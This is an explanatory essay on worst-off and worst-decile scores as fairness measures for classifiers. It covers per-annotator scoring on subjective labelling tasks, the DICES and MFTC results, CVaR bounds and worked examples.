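# Worst-off scores as a fairness criterion for classifiers: measuring the lowest-scoring tenth and knowing when the measure fails

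## What a worst-off score is and why people report one

A worst-off score measures how well a classifier works for the people it serves worst. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "hateful" and "not hateful" for comments. Developers usually grade one by its average accuracy, the share of all test items it gets right. To compute a worst-off score, an evaluator instead scores the classifier separately for each person and reports on the low end of those scores, most often the lowest tenth.

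Suppose a classifier has ten users who all count equally. Its accuracy is 95% for five of them, 90% for three more, 60% for the ninth and 40% for the tenth. The average accuracy of 84.5% looks respectable, but the tenth user's 40% is worse than random guessing would achieve if the task has two classes.

A second classifier with a 15.5% error rate for every user would have the same average, so the average gives no reason to prefer either one. Pooling the items can be even more misleading, because heavy users then count for more. Suppose the eight well-served users each submit 100 items and the other two submit 10 each. Accuracy over the pooled items rises to 92.1%, although the classifier has not improved for anyone. In *LEAF*, a benchmark for models trained across many devices, Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018) therefore ask evaluators to state whether every device or every data point counts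 equally. Counting data points equally favours the heaviest users.

### Unit, score and summary

Three choices define any worst-off score. The first is the unit that gets its own score before the evaluator picks out the lowest. A unit can be a user, an annotator (a person who labelled items in the dataset), a client (one device or institution that holds its own data) or a group of people. The choice matters because a unit's score is an average, which hides any differences within the unit.

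The simplest score to give each unit is accuracy, which the ten-user example uses. Work on hate speech and similar tasks more often uses macro-F1 or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, both explained below.

The last choice is how to summarise the low end, and here the ten users give quite different answers:

- The minimum is the score of the single worst-served user, 40%.
- The worst-decile mean is the average score of the lowest tenth of units. A tenth of ten users is one user, so this is also 40%.
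- The tenth-percentile score is the score of the unit just above the lowest tenth, here the ninth user, with 60%. It would stay at 60% even if the tenth user's accuracy fell to zero.
- Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups that the evaluator fixed in advance. Suppose the five best-served users and the tenth user write in English, and the other four write in Spanish. Accuracy is 85.8% for the English group and 82.5% for the Spanish group, so worst-group accuracy is 82.5%.

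In the last case, the worst-served user belongs to the group with the better score. The "worst-off" result for the same classifier and users can therefore be 40%, 60% or 82.5%, and readers learn little from such a number unless the paper names the unit and the summary.

### Whose labels count as correct

The example so far assumes that each item has a known right answer. That is reasonable for many tasks, but often not for judging hate speech, offensive language or the safety of a chatbot's reply, because careful people disagree about the same text. The standard fix is a majority vote among the annotators, which yields one "gold" label per item. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, repeat the common criticism that this practice treats all disagreement as noise and can exclude minority voices from the data. *The Alternative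 Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a test for when language models may replace human annotators, likewise recommends that evaluators consider minority opinions on such tasks, for example by giving more weight to items that a single annotator flagged as a problem.

Annotators disagree partly because of who they are. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites evidence that members of a community label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and that annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with how toxic they judge text to be, including text in African American English. In such cases, the majority label depends on which kind of annotator was more numerous.

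The alternative is to treat each annotator's labels as the truth for that annotator. Suppose five people label a comment and three call it hateful. Under majority vote, the comment is hateful and the other two people are mistaken. Under per-annotator scoring, a classifier that answers "hateful" is right for three people and wrong for two. Repeating this over all the items a person labelled gives the classifier's accuracy for that person, so each annotator becomes a unit, like the users in the first example. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer can't be right for all five people on this comment.

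Treating a person's labels as that person's truth is a working assumption. People also mislabel things out of fatigue or confusion, and some rush because the work pays by the item. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. They also warn against reading every difference as a difference between social groups, since demographic attributes do not consistently explain who labels what in less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. The assumption is easier to defend where disagreement is systematic than where the labels are mostly mistakes.

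### Hard labels, soft labels and the scores built on them

A hard label is a single predicted class, while a soft label gives a probability for every class. If a classifier gives a comment a 0.6 probability of being hateful and 0.4 of not being hateful, the soft label is (0.6, 0.4) and the hard label is "hateful". Annotations can take both forms too. If three of five annotators vote "hateful", the soft label is (0.6, 0.4) and the majority vote gives the hard label "hateful".

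F1 is a score for hard labels. It combines precision, the share of the comments flagged as hateful that really are hateful, with recall, the share of the hateful comments that the classifier flagged. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is their harmonic mean. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) defines it, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose an annotator called 10 of 100 comments hateful, and the classifier flags 10 comments, 5 of them correctly. Precision and recall for "hateful" are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5. For "not hateful" both are 85/90, so F1 is 0.94, and macro-F1 is 0.72. A classifier that never flags anything has the same accuracy, 90%, but its F1 for "hateful" is 0 and its macro-F1 is only 0.47. That difference is the main reason to prefer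 macro-F1 when one class is rare.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) compares soft labels. For two distributions p and q, let m be the distribution halfway between them. Then

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m),

where KL(p ‖ m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over classes of p × log(p/m). JS is 0 when the two distributions are equal and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 when they have no class in common. Lower is better, so the worst-off people are the ones with the highest JS.

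For the same prediction, (0.6, 0.4), JS is 0.24 for an annotator who called the comment hateful, whose distribution is (1, 0), and 0.40 for an annotator who called it not hateful. With hard labels, the first annotator gets a full match and the second gets nothing. JS also takes into account the 0.4 that the classifier put on the second annotator's answer. If that 0.4 rose to 0.45, the second annotator's JS would improve, but the hard label would not change.

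### Where the practice came from

Researchers began using worst-off scores in three areas. The first was federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays on many separate devices. Caldas and colleagues introduced accuracy at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of devices. In one of their tests on tweets, including users with very little data barely moved the median but sharply lowered the 25th percentile. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, questioned why a developer should train for the pooled data. In their example, the training data come mostly from expensive phones popular with engineers, while most of the eventual users own other phones and are not engineers. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, treated the shared model like scarce capacity in a wireless network, which engineers have to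 divide without starving some users. One baseline for their training method, q-FFL, was a vehicle-sensor model with 87.3% average accuracy but 43.0% on the worst tenth of devices. The second area was benchmarks with many users or groups. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets that test models on unfamiliar data. They found that a model for detecting toxic comments averaged 92.2% accuracy but scored 56.0% on its worst demographic group. They graded product-review models by the reviewer at the tenth percentile, where accuracy was 53.8% against an average of 71.9%. The third area was the study of annotator disagreement. Van der Meer and colleagues, who were testing ways to choose which annotators to ask, scored each annotator separately and averaged the worst tenth, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off members of society.

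These works share an aim, but they made the three choices differently.

| Work | Unit | Score | Summary of the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caldas and colleagues | device | accuracy | tenth percentile |
| Mohri and colleagues | client or cluster of clients | loss | highest loss on any mixture of clients |
| Li and colleagues | device | accuracy | worst tenth of devices |
| Koh and colleagues, product reviews | reviewer | accuracy | tenth percentile |
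| Koh and colleagues, toxic comments | demographic group | accuracy | lowest group |
| van der Meer and colleagues | annotator | F1 and JS | average of the worst tenth |

### How it differs from equalising rates between groups

Most of the literature on fair classification instead asks that some rate be equal across groups defined by a protected attribute such as race or gender. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) set out three such criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For a lender, demographic parity means approving the same share of applicants in each group. Equalised odds requires approval rates to be equal across groups among people who would repay, and also equal across groups among people who would default. Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among people who would repay. Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity, partly because a lender could satisfy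 it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same share of each group.

All three criteria measure the gap between groups, and a developer can close that gap without improving the result at the bottom, which is what a worst-off score measures. Suppose a developer equalizes error rates for the ten users by corrupting the answers of the nine better-served users until everyone has an error rate of 60%. The gap falls to zero, but average accuracy drops from 84.5% to 40% and the tenth user's error rate is unchanged. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and argue that many existing fairness methods do it in milder forms. In cancer detection, it would mean missing more cancers in one group to match the miss rate in another. They propose that developers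 instead set a minimum acceptable rate for every group, which is much closer to a worst-off score.

Equalising error rates can never serve the worst-off group better than making the highest group error as low as possible. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) compares a model that equalises error between groups with a minimax model, whose highest group error is as low as any available model can make it. If the equalised model has error g in every group, the minimax model's highest group error is at most g, so every group does at least as well as under equal errors. If any group does strictly better, the equalised model was raising that group's error without helping any other group. The paper gives the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Nearly everyone such a system covers is already disadvantaged, so if equalising errors makes it less accurate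 for some families, those harmed are mostly disadvantaged too.

Fairness can also be defined as evenness. Li and colleagues think it makes no sense to demand identical accuracy on every device when the devices hold such different data. They call one model fairer than another if its accuracy is more uniform across devices, which they mostly measure by variance. This is less strict than requiring equal accuracy, but it is still about spread. The corrupted classifier above has zero variance, which is why they ask for more uniformity only while average accuracy stays about the same.

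Worst-off scores also miss differences among the groups above the minimum. In the same example, the original classifier and the corrupted one both have a minimum of 40%, so they would rank as equals on that score alone. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) shows that with more than two groups, many models can share the lowest possible worst-group error and still differ greatly in their errors on the remaining groups. It proposes choosing, among those models, the one with the lowest second-highest group error, and so on. Diana and colleagues offer a simpler rule in which you set a limit on every group's error and then pick the model with the lowest overall error that stays within it.

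## Computing the score for the lowest-scoring tenth

To compute a worst-decile mean over annotators, an evaluator goes through five steps:

1. Split the items into training, validation and test sets, keeping all the labels for one item in the same set.
2. Train the classifier and score it separately for each annotator, on the test items that this person labelled and with the person's own labels as the right answers.
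3. Sort the annotators by score.
4. Average the scores of the worst tenth.
5. Repeat with other splits and other random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training), and average the results.

What the score measures depends on how the evaluator splits the data. If the evaluator keeps all the labels for a text together, the test set contains only new texts. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), who tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, instead set aside 5% of the individual labels, so every test text also appears in training with other people's labels. This split measures how well an algorithm predicts missing opinions about texts it has already seen. It also makes people with few labels less likely to appear in the test set. An annotator without test labels has no score and can't be counted among the lowest, so it helps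 to report how many annotators have scores.

### An example with 20 annotators

Suppose 20 annotators labelled comments as hateful or not, and the score is accuracy. The table gives invented results for three splits. Annotators 5 to 20 all have the same score.

| Annotator | Test labels per split | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 20 | 45% | 45% | 60% |
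| 3 | 20 | 55% | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| 5 to 20 | 40 each | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Mean of the lowest two | | 37.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

The lowest-scoring tenth of 20 annotators is two people. In split 1, they are annotators 1 and 2, whose mean score is 37.5%, compared with 77.5% for all 20. In split 2, they are annotators 2 and 3, and in split 3, annotators 1 and 4. Averaging the results from the three splits gives a worst-decile mean of 40.8%.

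The order of the last two steps matters. If the evaluator averages each person's score over the three splits and then picks the lowest two, the result is 45%. Van der Meer and colleagues pick the lowest tenth in each split and then average those scores, which is the method that gave 40.8%. Averaging each person's scores first can never give a lower number, because picking anew in each split catches whoever scored lowest in that split. It comes closer to describing the people the classifier consistently serves worst, but it only works if the same people have test labels in every split.

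### Annotator-centric active learning

The worst-decile mean was a by-product of van der Meer and colleagues' work on how to spend a limited annotation budget. In active learning, a program repeatedly picks a batch of unlabelled texts, buys labels for them and retrains the classifier, so that the money goes to the most useful texts. The usual version assumes that someone can supply the correct label, which nobody can do on subjective tasks. In their version, which they call annotator-centric active learning, the program therefore also picks which annotator to ask about each text.

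The program picks texts either at random or by how uncertain the current classifier is about them. For the annotator, the study compares four rules:

- Pick anyone at random.
- Pick the person who has most often used the label that is rarest so far.
- Pick the person whose earlier texts are least similar to the new one.
- Pick the person who differs most from the other available annotators, judging by the texts they labelled and the labels they gave.

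The experiments simulate annotation on existing datasets by revealing labels that people had already given. Van der Meer and colleagues train TinyBERT, a small language model, to output one probability distribution per text. The prediction for a text is therefore the same for every annotator, and annotators' scores differ only because their labels and texts differ. The researchers compare their method with conventional active learning, which collects every available label for each text it picks, and with ordinary training on all the data.

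The study grades each classifier conventionally, with macro-F1 against the majority label and JS against the distribution of everyone's labels. It adds four scores based on individual annotators. Per-annotator F1 is the macro-F1 against each person's own labels, averaged over people, and per-annotator JS is the same average for JS. The other two average only the worst tenth of those individual scores. The stated reason for using a tenth of the annotators is "to mitigate noise", since a single annotator may score lowest by chance.

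### The datasets: DICES and MFTC

DICES is a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a large and varied pool of raters judge each conversation, whereas most datasets use three to five raters per item. The part that van der Meer and colleagues use has 990 conversations and 72,103 labels from 172 raters in the United States and India, or about 73 labels per conversation. Each label is yes, no or unsure. A tenth of the conversations go into the test set, so each rater has about 42 test labels on average.

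The worst tenth on DICES is 17 people, and some of them may have been careless. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 173 raters for these conversations and flagged 13 for low-quality work, using criteria such as suspicious speed or giving every conversation the same label. Removing them would leave 160 raters rather than 172, so most or all of them probably stayed in the data. A rater who always gives the same label easily ends up near the bottom on macro-F1, because F1 is zero for every other class that the classifier predicts for that person.

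The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC) contains 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators labelled for moral content such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports that most tweets have three or four labels, a few annotators did a large part of the work, and some groups of annotators have few or no tweets in common. An MFTC annotator's low score may therefore reflect harder tweets, not only an unusual point of view. DICES has the same problem to a lesser degree, since each rater saw only some of the conversations. A smaller companion set avoids the problem because every rater judged all 350 conversations.

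For the "care" task, the classifier predicts whether an annotator saw care expressed in a tweet. Van der Meer and colleagues removed some of the tweets without moral content, which left 8,434 tweets with 31,310 labels.

### Results

The table shows the scores on the test set, averaged over three splits and seeds. For methods with several variants, the table gives the range. F1 is on a scale from 0 to 100.

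| Dataset and method | Per-annotator F1 | Worst-decile F1 | Per-annotator JS | Worst-decile JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, all data | 37.1 | 12.3 | 0.211 | 0.479 |
| DICES, conventional active learning | 38.4–41.4 | 11.7–13.3 | 0.191–0.192 | 0.425–0.427 |
| DICES, annotator selection | 42.4–44.2 | 15.5–18.4 | 0.186–0.203 | 0.370–0.453 |
| MFTC care, all data | 51.2 | 37.7 | 0.179 | 0.251 |
| MFTC care, conventional active learning | 58.3–58.6 | 35.7–39.2 | 0.141–0.144 | 0.253–0.255 |
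| MFTC care, annotator selection | 58.6–61.6 | 35.1–42.3 | 0.141–0.145 | 0.243–0.258 |

On DICES, every variant of annotator selection beats, on all four scores, training on all the data, and uses 30% to 38% fewer labels. The F1 for the worst tenth is still less than half the average. The conventional score, macro-F1 against the majority label, would not have shown this. It is 59.0 for the classifier trained on all the data, whose F1 for the worst tenth is 12.3.

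Not all of the improvement comes from choosing annotators well. Van der Meer and colleagues trained on all the data with a learning rate (the size of each training update) ten times higher than for the other methods. Conventional active learning with random texts shows how much the training settings may matter, because it had acquired 99.9% of the DICES labels by its best checkpoint. With practically the same data, it reached a per-annotator F1 of 41.4, compared with 37.1 for training on all the data, and a worst-decile F1 of 13.3, compared with 12.3. On MFTC care, the same comparison gives a per-annotator F1 of 58.6 instead of 51.2, so most of the rise in the MFTC average does not come from annotator selection. For the worst tenth on DICES, 13.3 is the fairer baseline, and annotator selection still improves on it by 2 to 5 points.

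The differences between the annotator-selection variants on DICES are probably too small to interpret. Each round took a batch of 792 conversations, the entire training set, so picking texts at random and picking uncertain texts selected the same conversations. The two methods have identical results for three of the four annotator rules. For the rule that looks for dissimilar earlier texts, worst-decile F1 is 16.4 with one method and 18.4 with the other. That gap can't come from the choice of conversations, so it gives a rough idea of how much the score varies by chance. Choosing annotators at random scored 16.7, which is within two points of the best result.

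On MFTC care, annotator selection had no clear effect on the score for the worst tenth. The eight variants average 37.9, against 37.7 for training on all the data. The 11 classifiers produced only six different worst-decile F1 scores, with 35.7 and 37.7 each appearing three times, as one would expect if the score depends on very few people. The problem is worse on other tasks in the study. The MFTC loyalty score is almost constant, and every method scores zero on the hate speech dataset.

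### Weighting people or labels equally

Per-annotator F1 counts every person equally, while a single F1 computed over all the test labels gives more weight to people with many labels. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) report both in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, and which model scores higher depends on the measure. One of their models learns only from majority labels and gives everyone the same answer, while another has a separate output layer for each annotator. On a dataset of offensive tweets, the majority model scores higher on per-annotator F1 (66.8 to 61.9) but lower on pooled F1 (72.0 to 74.2). The order reverses in the same way on their other two datasets, which cover irony and toxicity. They attribute this to the output layers for people with few labels not getting enough training. These people also contribute few test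 labels, so errors on their labels have little effect on pooled F1.

A third option is to weight items equally. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report on a competition in predicting annotators' labels, averages the errors within each item and then averages over items. A label then counts for more if few other people labelled the same item, which is hard to justify in a score about people.

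The two versions of F1 can differ even when annotators have similar workloads. In *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025) adapt a language model to each of 74 annotators of an irony dataset, who each labelled about 200 posts. They report an F1 of 53.2 when people count equally and 65.1 for the pooled labels. The scores probably differ because F1 isn't a simple average. Suppose annotator A calls 90 of 100 test posts ironic and annotator B calls 10 of 100 ironic. A model that always predicts "ironic" for A and never for B gets 180 of the 200 labels right, and its pooled macro-F1 is 0.90. But it predicts only one class for each person, so each person's F1 for the other class is zero and their macro-F1 is 0.47. A model can therefore get a high pooled score by learning how often each person says "ironic", even if it can't tell which posts that person would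 pick.

For a worst-off score, I think counting people equally is clearly the better default, since the score is supposed to describe people. The main argument for weighting annotators by their number of test labels is that scores based on more labels are more stable. Lowmanstone and colleagues use such weights for this reason, which makes sense in a regression that estimates a trend across thousands of people. In a worst-off score, the same weights would reduce the influence of people with few labels, who already count for less in a pooled average. In split 1 of the invented example, pooling the labels of the two lowest-scoring annotators would raise the result from 37.5% to 40%, because the lower-scoring one has fewer labels.

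### Mean or percentile, and how to round

The tenth-percentile score in split 1 is 55%, the score of annotator 3. If the accuracy for annotator 1 fell from 30% to zero, the worst-decile mean would fall from 37.5% to 22.5%, but the tenth percentile would stay the same. Reporting both takes no extra work, and they suit different purposes. The mean is better for noticing when somebody is very badly served. The percentile is safer when a few annotators may have clicked at random, as on DICES, because it doesn't depend on how low their scores are.

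The mean removes more noise when there are more people in the tail. If the random errors in their scores are independent and about equally large, averaging the 17 people in the DICES tail cuts the typical error to about a quarter of one person's, while averaging the two in the MFTC tail cuts it only to about 70%. Van der Meer and colleagues' reason for averaging is therefore much stronger for DICES than for MFTC.

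A tenth of the 23 MFTC annotators is 2.3 people, which rounds to two. Rounding up to three gives a higher score, since the third person is by definition better served than the other two. One can also give the third person a weight of 0.3:

worst-decile mean = (s₁ + s₂ + 0.3 × s₃) / 2.3,

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three lowest scores in order. With scores of 30%, 45% and 55%, the result is 37.5% for two people, 43.3% for three and 39.8% with the fractional weight. A difference of almost six points from rounding alone is larger than most of the differences between methods in the results above. On DICES, the choice between 17 and 18 people hardly matters. With fewer than ten annotators, a tenth is less than one person and the score becomes the minimum.

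### Which end of the list is the worst

Because a lower JS is better, reusing the sorting code for accuracy and F1 would select the best-served tenth instead of the worst-served. The paper by van der Meer and colleagues describes worst-decile JS as the average of the "10% lowest JS scores per annotator", which would be the best-served people, but its results show that this is only a wording error. For the DICES classifier trained on all the data, worst-decile JS is 0.479 and the average over everyone is 0.211, and the mean of the lowest tenth can't be higher than the mean of the whole group. Anyone checking a published score can use the same test.

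### Choosing the checkpoint

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the classifier, and the evaluator has to pick one before looking at the test set. Van der Meer and colleagues take the checkpoint with the lowest conventional JS on the validation set. They write "highest" in one sentence of the paper but "lowest" in the caption of the results table, and Van der Meer (2025) repeats both in the doctoral thesis *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence*. The rule is the same for every method and uses all the validation labels, so it is fairly stable.

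Choosing a classifier by conventional JS doesn't select for the worst-off and may well work against them. On DICES, the rule of asking the most unusual annotator produced the worst conventional JS of any method, 0.142, but the best worst-decile JS, 0.370. Someone choosing between the finished classifiers by conventional JS would have rejected the one that did best for the worst tenth. The two scores also diverge within a single training run, where worst-decile JS tends to rise as the classifier learns the overall distribution of labels.

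Selecting a checkpoint by the worst-decile score itself is risky because that score depends on so little data. The DICES validation set has only about 42 labels per rater, and annotator selection ran for up to 50 rounds there, so the best of 50 noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance. On MFTC, the choice would depend on two people. Per-annotator F1 or JS seems like a reasonable compromise, since it averages over all annotators and counts each one equally. Evaluators should report which score they used, because a low worst-decile result may come from the choice of checkpoint and not from the training method.

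## Relating the lowest tenth to worst-group and distributionally robust accuracy

Unlike worst-group accuracy, the worst-decile mean doesn't depend on which groups the evaluator named in advance. It is a lower bound on the average score of any group that makes up at least a tenth of the people. A developer who never recorded anyone's age or first language can therefore still give a minimum for the average score of older users or non-native speakers, if those groups are that large. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) derives such bounds for groups of any size and shows how to estimate them from data.

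They work with losses, for which higher is worse. For accuracy, the loss is the error rate. For F1, one can use 1 − F1, and JS is already a loss. A worst-decile accuracy of 40% is an error rate of 60% on the worst tenth.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Pick a fraction α, such as a tenth, and write P for the whole population of units. A subpopulation Q is large enough to count if

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α,

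where Q′ is everyone else. In words, one can split the population into Q and a remainder so that Q makes up at least a share α of the total. The members of Q need not have anything in common. Q may also contain a fraction of a unit, which matters when a tenth of the units isn't a whole number.

Let W(α) be the highest average loss of any such subpopulation. Checking them all is hopeless for realistic numbers of people, since ten users alone form 638 different groups of five or more. It is also unnecessary. For n equally weighted units:

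1. Each unit has weight 1/n in the population. If Q makes up a share a of the population, no unit can have a weight above 1/(an) in Q, and this is at most 1/(αn).
2. Conversely, any set of weights that sum to 1 and stay within 1/(αn) describes a valid subpopulation, because taking αQ away from P never leaves a unit with negative weight.
3. The worst subpopulation is therefore the set of weights under this cap that gives the highest weighted average loss. To find it, give the full 1/(αn) to the unit with the highest loss, then to the next highest, and so on until the weights sum to 1.
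4. The weights reach 1 after αn units, so W(α) is the plain average of the αn highest losses. If αn isn't a whole number, the last unit gets whatever weight is left.

This average is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the per-unit loss, a measure from finance. At α = 0.1 it is the worst-decile mean, expressed as a loss. For the 23 annotators of the MFTC, it is the version of that mean that gives the third-lowest person a weight of 0.3. CVaR is also a distributionally robust loss, meaning the worst expected loss over a specified set of populations. Here the set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the whole.

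There is a second way to calculate W(α), which Li, Namkoong and Xia use for estimation:

W(α) = the minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × E[(L − η)₊] },

where L is the loss of a random unit and (L − η)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds the threshold η, or zero if it doesn't. To see why this works, take any threshold η. A subpopulation's average loss is at most η plus its average excess over η. No unit counts for more than 1/α times its usual weight, so that average excess is at most 1/α times the average excess in the whole population. Every η therefore gives an upper bound on W(α). The bound is exact when η is the (1 − α)-quantile of the losses, the level that separates the worst share α from the rest.

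The ten users from the first example have error rates of 5% (five users), 10% (three users), 40% and 60%. For the worst half, a threshold of zero gives a bound of 31% and a threshold of 20% gives 32%. A threshold of 10%, which is a valid quantile here, gives 10% + 2 × 8% = 26%, the average of the five highest error rates.

Many papers define CVaR more simply as the average loss beyond the quantile, which can give the wrong value when several units tie at the quantile. The worst three of the ten users have error rates of 60%, 40% and 10%, so W(0.3) is 36.7%. The quantile is 10%, and three users tie there. Averaging everyone at or above it gives 26%, and averaging everyone strictly above it gives 50%. Such ties are common when people have only a few test labels each, so it is safer to sort the scores and average the required number, starting from the worst.

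### What the bound says about groups

Any group with a share of at least α is one of the subpopulations in the set, so its average loss can't exceed W(α). Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use this to motivate CVaR as a substitute for worst-group loss when nobody has recorded the groups, with α close to the share of the smallest group that matters. For the ten users, the bounds are:

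| Share of users in the group | Highest possible average error |
|---|---|
| at least 10% | 60% |
| at least 20% | 50% |
| at least 30% | 36.7% |
| at least 40% | 30% |
| at least 50% | 26% |
| everyone | 15.5% |

The bound also covers combinations of attributes that nobody thought to check. In an example from Li, Namkoong and Xia, models predicted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and their error varied much more between combinations of age and race than between age groups or races taken separately.

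The bound can be very loose, however. If one group contains the user with 60% error and four of the users with 5% error, and a second group contains the other five users, the groups have error rates of 16% and 15%, so worst-group error is 16%. The worst half of the users has 26% error and the worst tenth has 60%. Both are valid upper bounds for these two groups, but 60% is a poor estimate of worst-group error. The bound for the worst half is exact only if one group contains the five worst-served users.

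If the groups cover everyone and losses can't be negative, the worst-decile loss is at most ten times the worst-group loss. This is because the worst group's loss is at least the overall average, and W(α) is at most 1/α times that average. The ratio reaches ten when the classifier gets everything wrong for a tenth of the people and everything right for the others, and every group contains the same mix. Each group then has 10% error, while the worst tenth has 100%.

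Groups smaller than α get a weaker guarantee. A group with a share p below α can have a loss as high as (α/p) × W(α). With a worst-decile error of 30%, a group that makes up 5% of the people could have 60% error. For a group of 2%, the bound is 150%, so it doesn't rule out any error rate. This is a serious gap because small minorities are often the people an evaluator worries about most.

Two details matter when applying the bound to annotators:

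- It applies to the average of the members' individual scores, with each person counting equally. It does not cover an F1 computed on a group's pooled labels.
- Real groups consist of whole people, so the bound can be slightly pessimistic. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which uses the same guarantee for subgroups, notes that CVaR need not equal the worst case over actual groups when single units carry noticeable weight. In the earlier rounding example with 23 annotators, the smallest group that makes up a tenth has three members and can't average below 43.3%, whereas the fractional worst-decile mean is 39.8%.

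### The order of averaging

The result also depends on how much the evaluator averages before selecting the worst cases. Suppose each of the ten users submits 100 items, and consider the worst half again. Its error is 16% when the units are the two groups of five, 26% when they are users, and 31% when they are single items. The last figure is 31% because 155 of the 1,000 predictions are wrong and the worst 500 items include all of them. Splitting units more finely never lowers the worst half's error, because a unit's average hides the variation inside it.

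At small values of α, single items give an almost useless score. A prediction is either right or wrong, so its loss is 0 or 1 and the worst tenth of the items fills up with errors first. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove that any classifier without a random component has

CVaR = min(1, error/α).

A classifier with an overall accuracy of 90% or less has zero accuracy on its worst tenth of examples. Above 90%, accuracy on the worst tenth only restates the average on a different scale, so 4% error overall becomes 40% error on the worst tenth. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, shows that with right-or-wrong losses, a classifier with the lowest average error is also optimal by quantiles, CVaR and many other distributionally robust losses. Choosing among these criteria therefore gains nothing.

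This need not happen when the units are people, because a person's error rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The ten users' overall error is 15.5%, so accuracy on the worst tenth of their items is zero, but accuracy for the worst tenth of users is 40%. The advantage disappears if each person has only one test label, since each person is then a single item, or if nearly everyone has a perfect score. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves that CVaR equals the average divided by α whenever at least a share 1 − α of the losses are zero. If nine in ten people have no errors, the worst-decile error is therefore ten times the average error and adds no information.

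An evaluator could also find the worst tenth of each person's items and then average over people. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, discuss such variants of CVaR. For the ten users, the three orders give very different errors at α = 0.1:

| Order of averaging | Error |
|---|---|
| Pool all items, then take the worst tenth | 100% |
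| Take the worst tenth of each user's items, then average over users | 75% |
| Average each user's items, then take the worst tenth of users | 60% |

Only the last of these is a worst-off score for people. When a paper reports performance on "the worst 10%", the phrase may refer to something else. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, averages a risk score over the worst 5% of prompts. Because the risk score is graded, the average doesn't collapse to zero or one, but it describes the riskiest prompts, not the people a model serves worst.

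Zhai and colleagues avoid the collapse with classifiers that choose at random between several models. Suppose five models each have 90% accuracy, and at least four are right on every item. Picking one at random for each prediction still gives 90% accuracy, but no item has more than a one-in-five chance of an error. The CVaR loss at α = 0.1 therefore falls from 1 to 0.2. Much of this gain comes from averaging over the random choice before selecting the worst items, and users still get wrong answers on 10% of items on average.

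### Which summaries count as measures of fairness

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, ask more generally how to combine the average loss of each group into a single number that rewards fairness. They call a classifier perfectly fair if all groups have the same average loss. They also list seven properties that a good summary of these losses should have, and CVaR over groups has all seven.

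Monotonicity rules out the levelling down described earlier. If one classifier has a loss no higher than another's for every group, its summary can't be higher either. The average plus a penalty for spread can violate this. For the ten users, the original classifier has an average error of 15.5% and a standard deviation of 18.0 percentage points, so the average plus three standard deviations is 69.4%. The corrupted classifier has 60% error for everyone, so it scores 60% and ranks as better. CVaR never ranks it as better. The two classifiers tie at α = 0.1, and the original has the lower CVaR at any larger α.

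Another property, aversity, penalizes any inequality between groups by requiring the summary to be higher than the plain average whenever groups differ. Convexity, together with the way the summary scales, prevents a developer from lowering the summary by dividing people into finer groups. Under law invariance, the summary depends only on the distribution of losses, not on who bears them. This helps an evaluator who has no demographic data, but it also means that CVaR gives no priority to a group with a history of mistreatment. Williamson and Menon let evaluators give such groups extra weight before calculating the summary.

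In their framework, α moves CVaR between two principles of justice. As the tail shrinks, CVaR approaches the loss of the worst-off group, and minimising it becomes the maximin rule, which they trace to Rawls. When the tail includes everyone, CVaR is the average loss, which they link to the economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer if groups have equal weight. The worst-decile mean is fairly close to the maximin end. Comparing papers requires checking which way α runs. Williamson and Menon write α = 0.9 for the worst tenth, and *SHARP* likewise uses 0.95 for the worst 5%.

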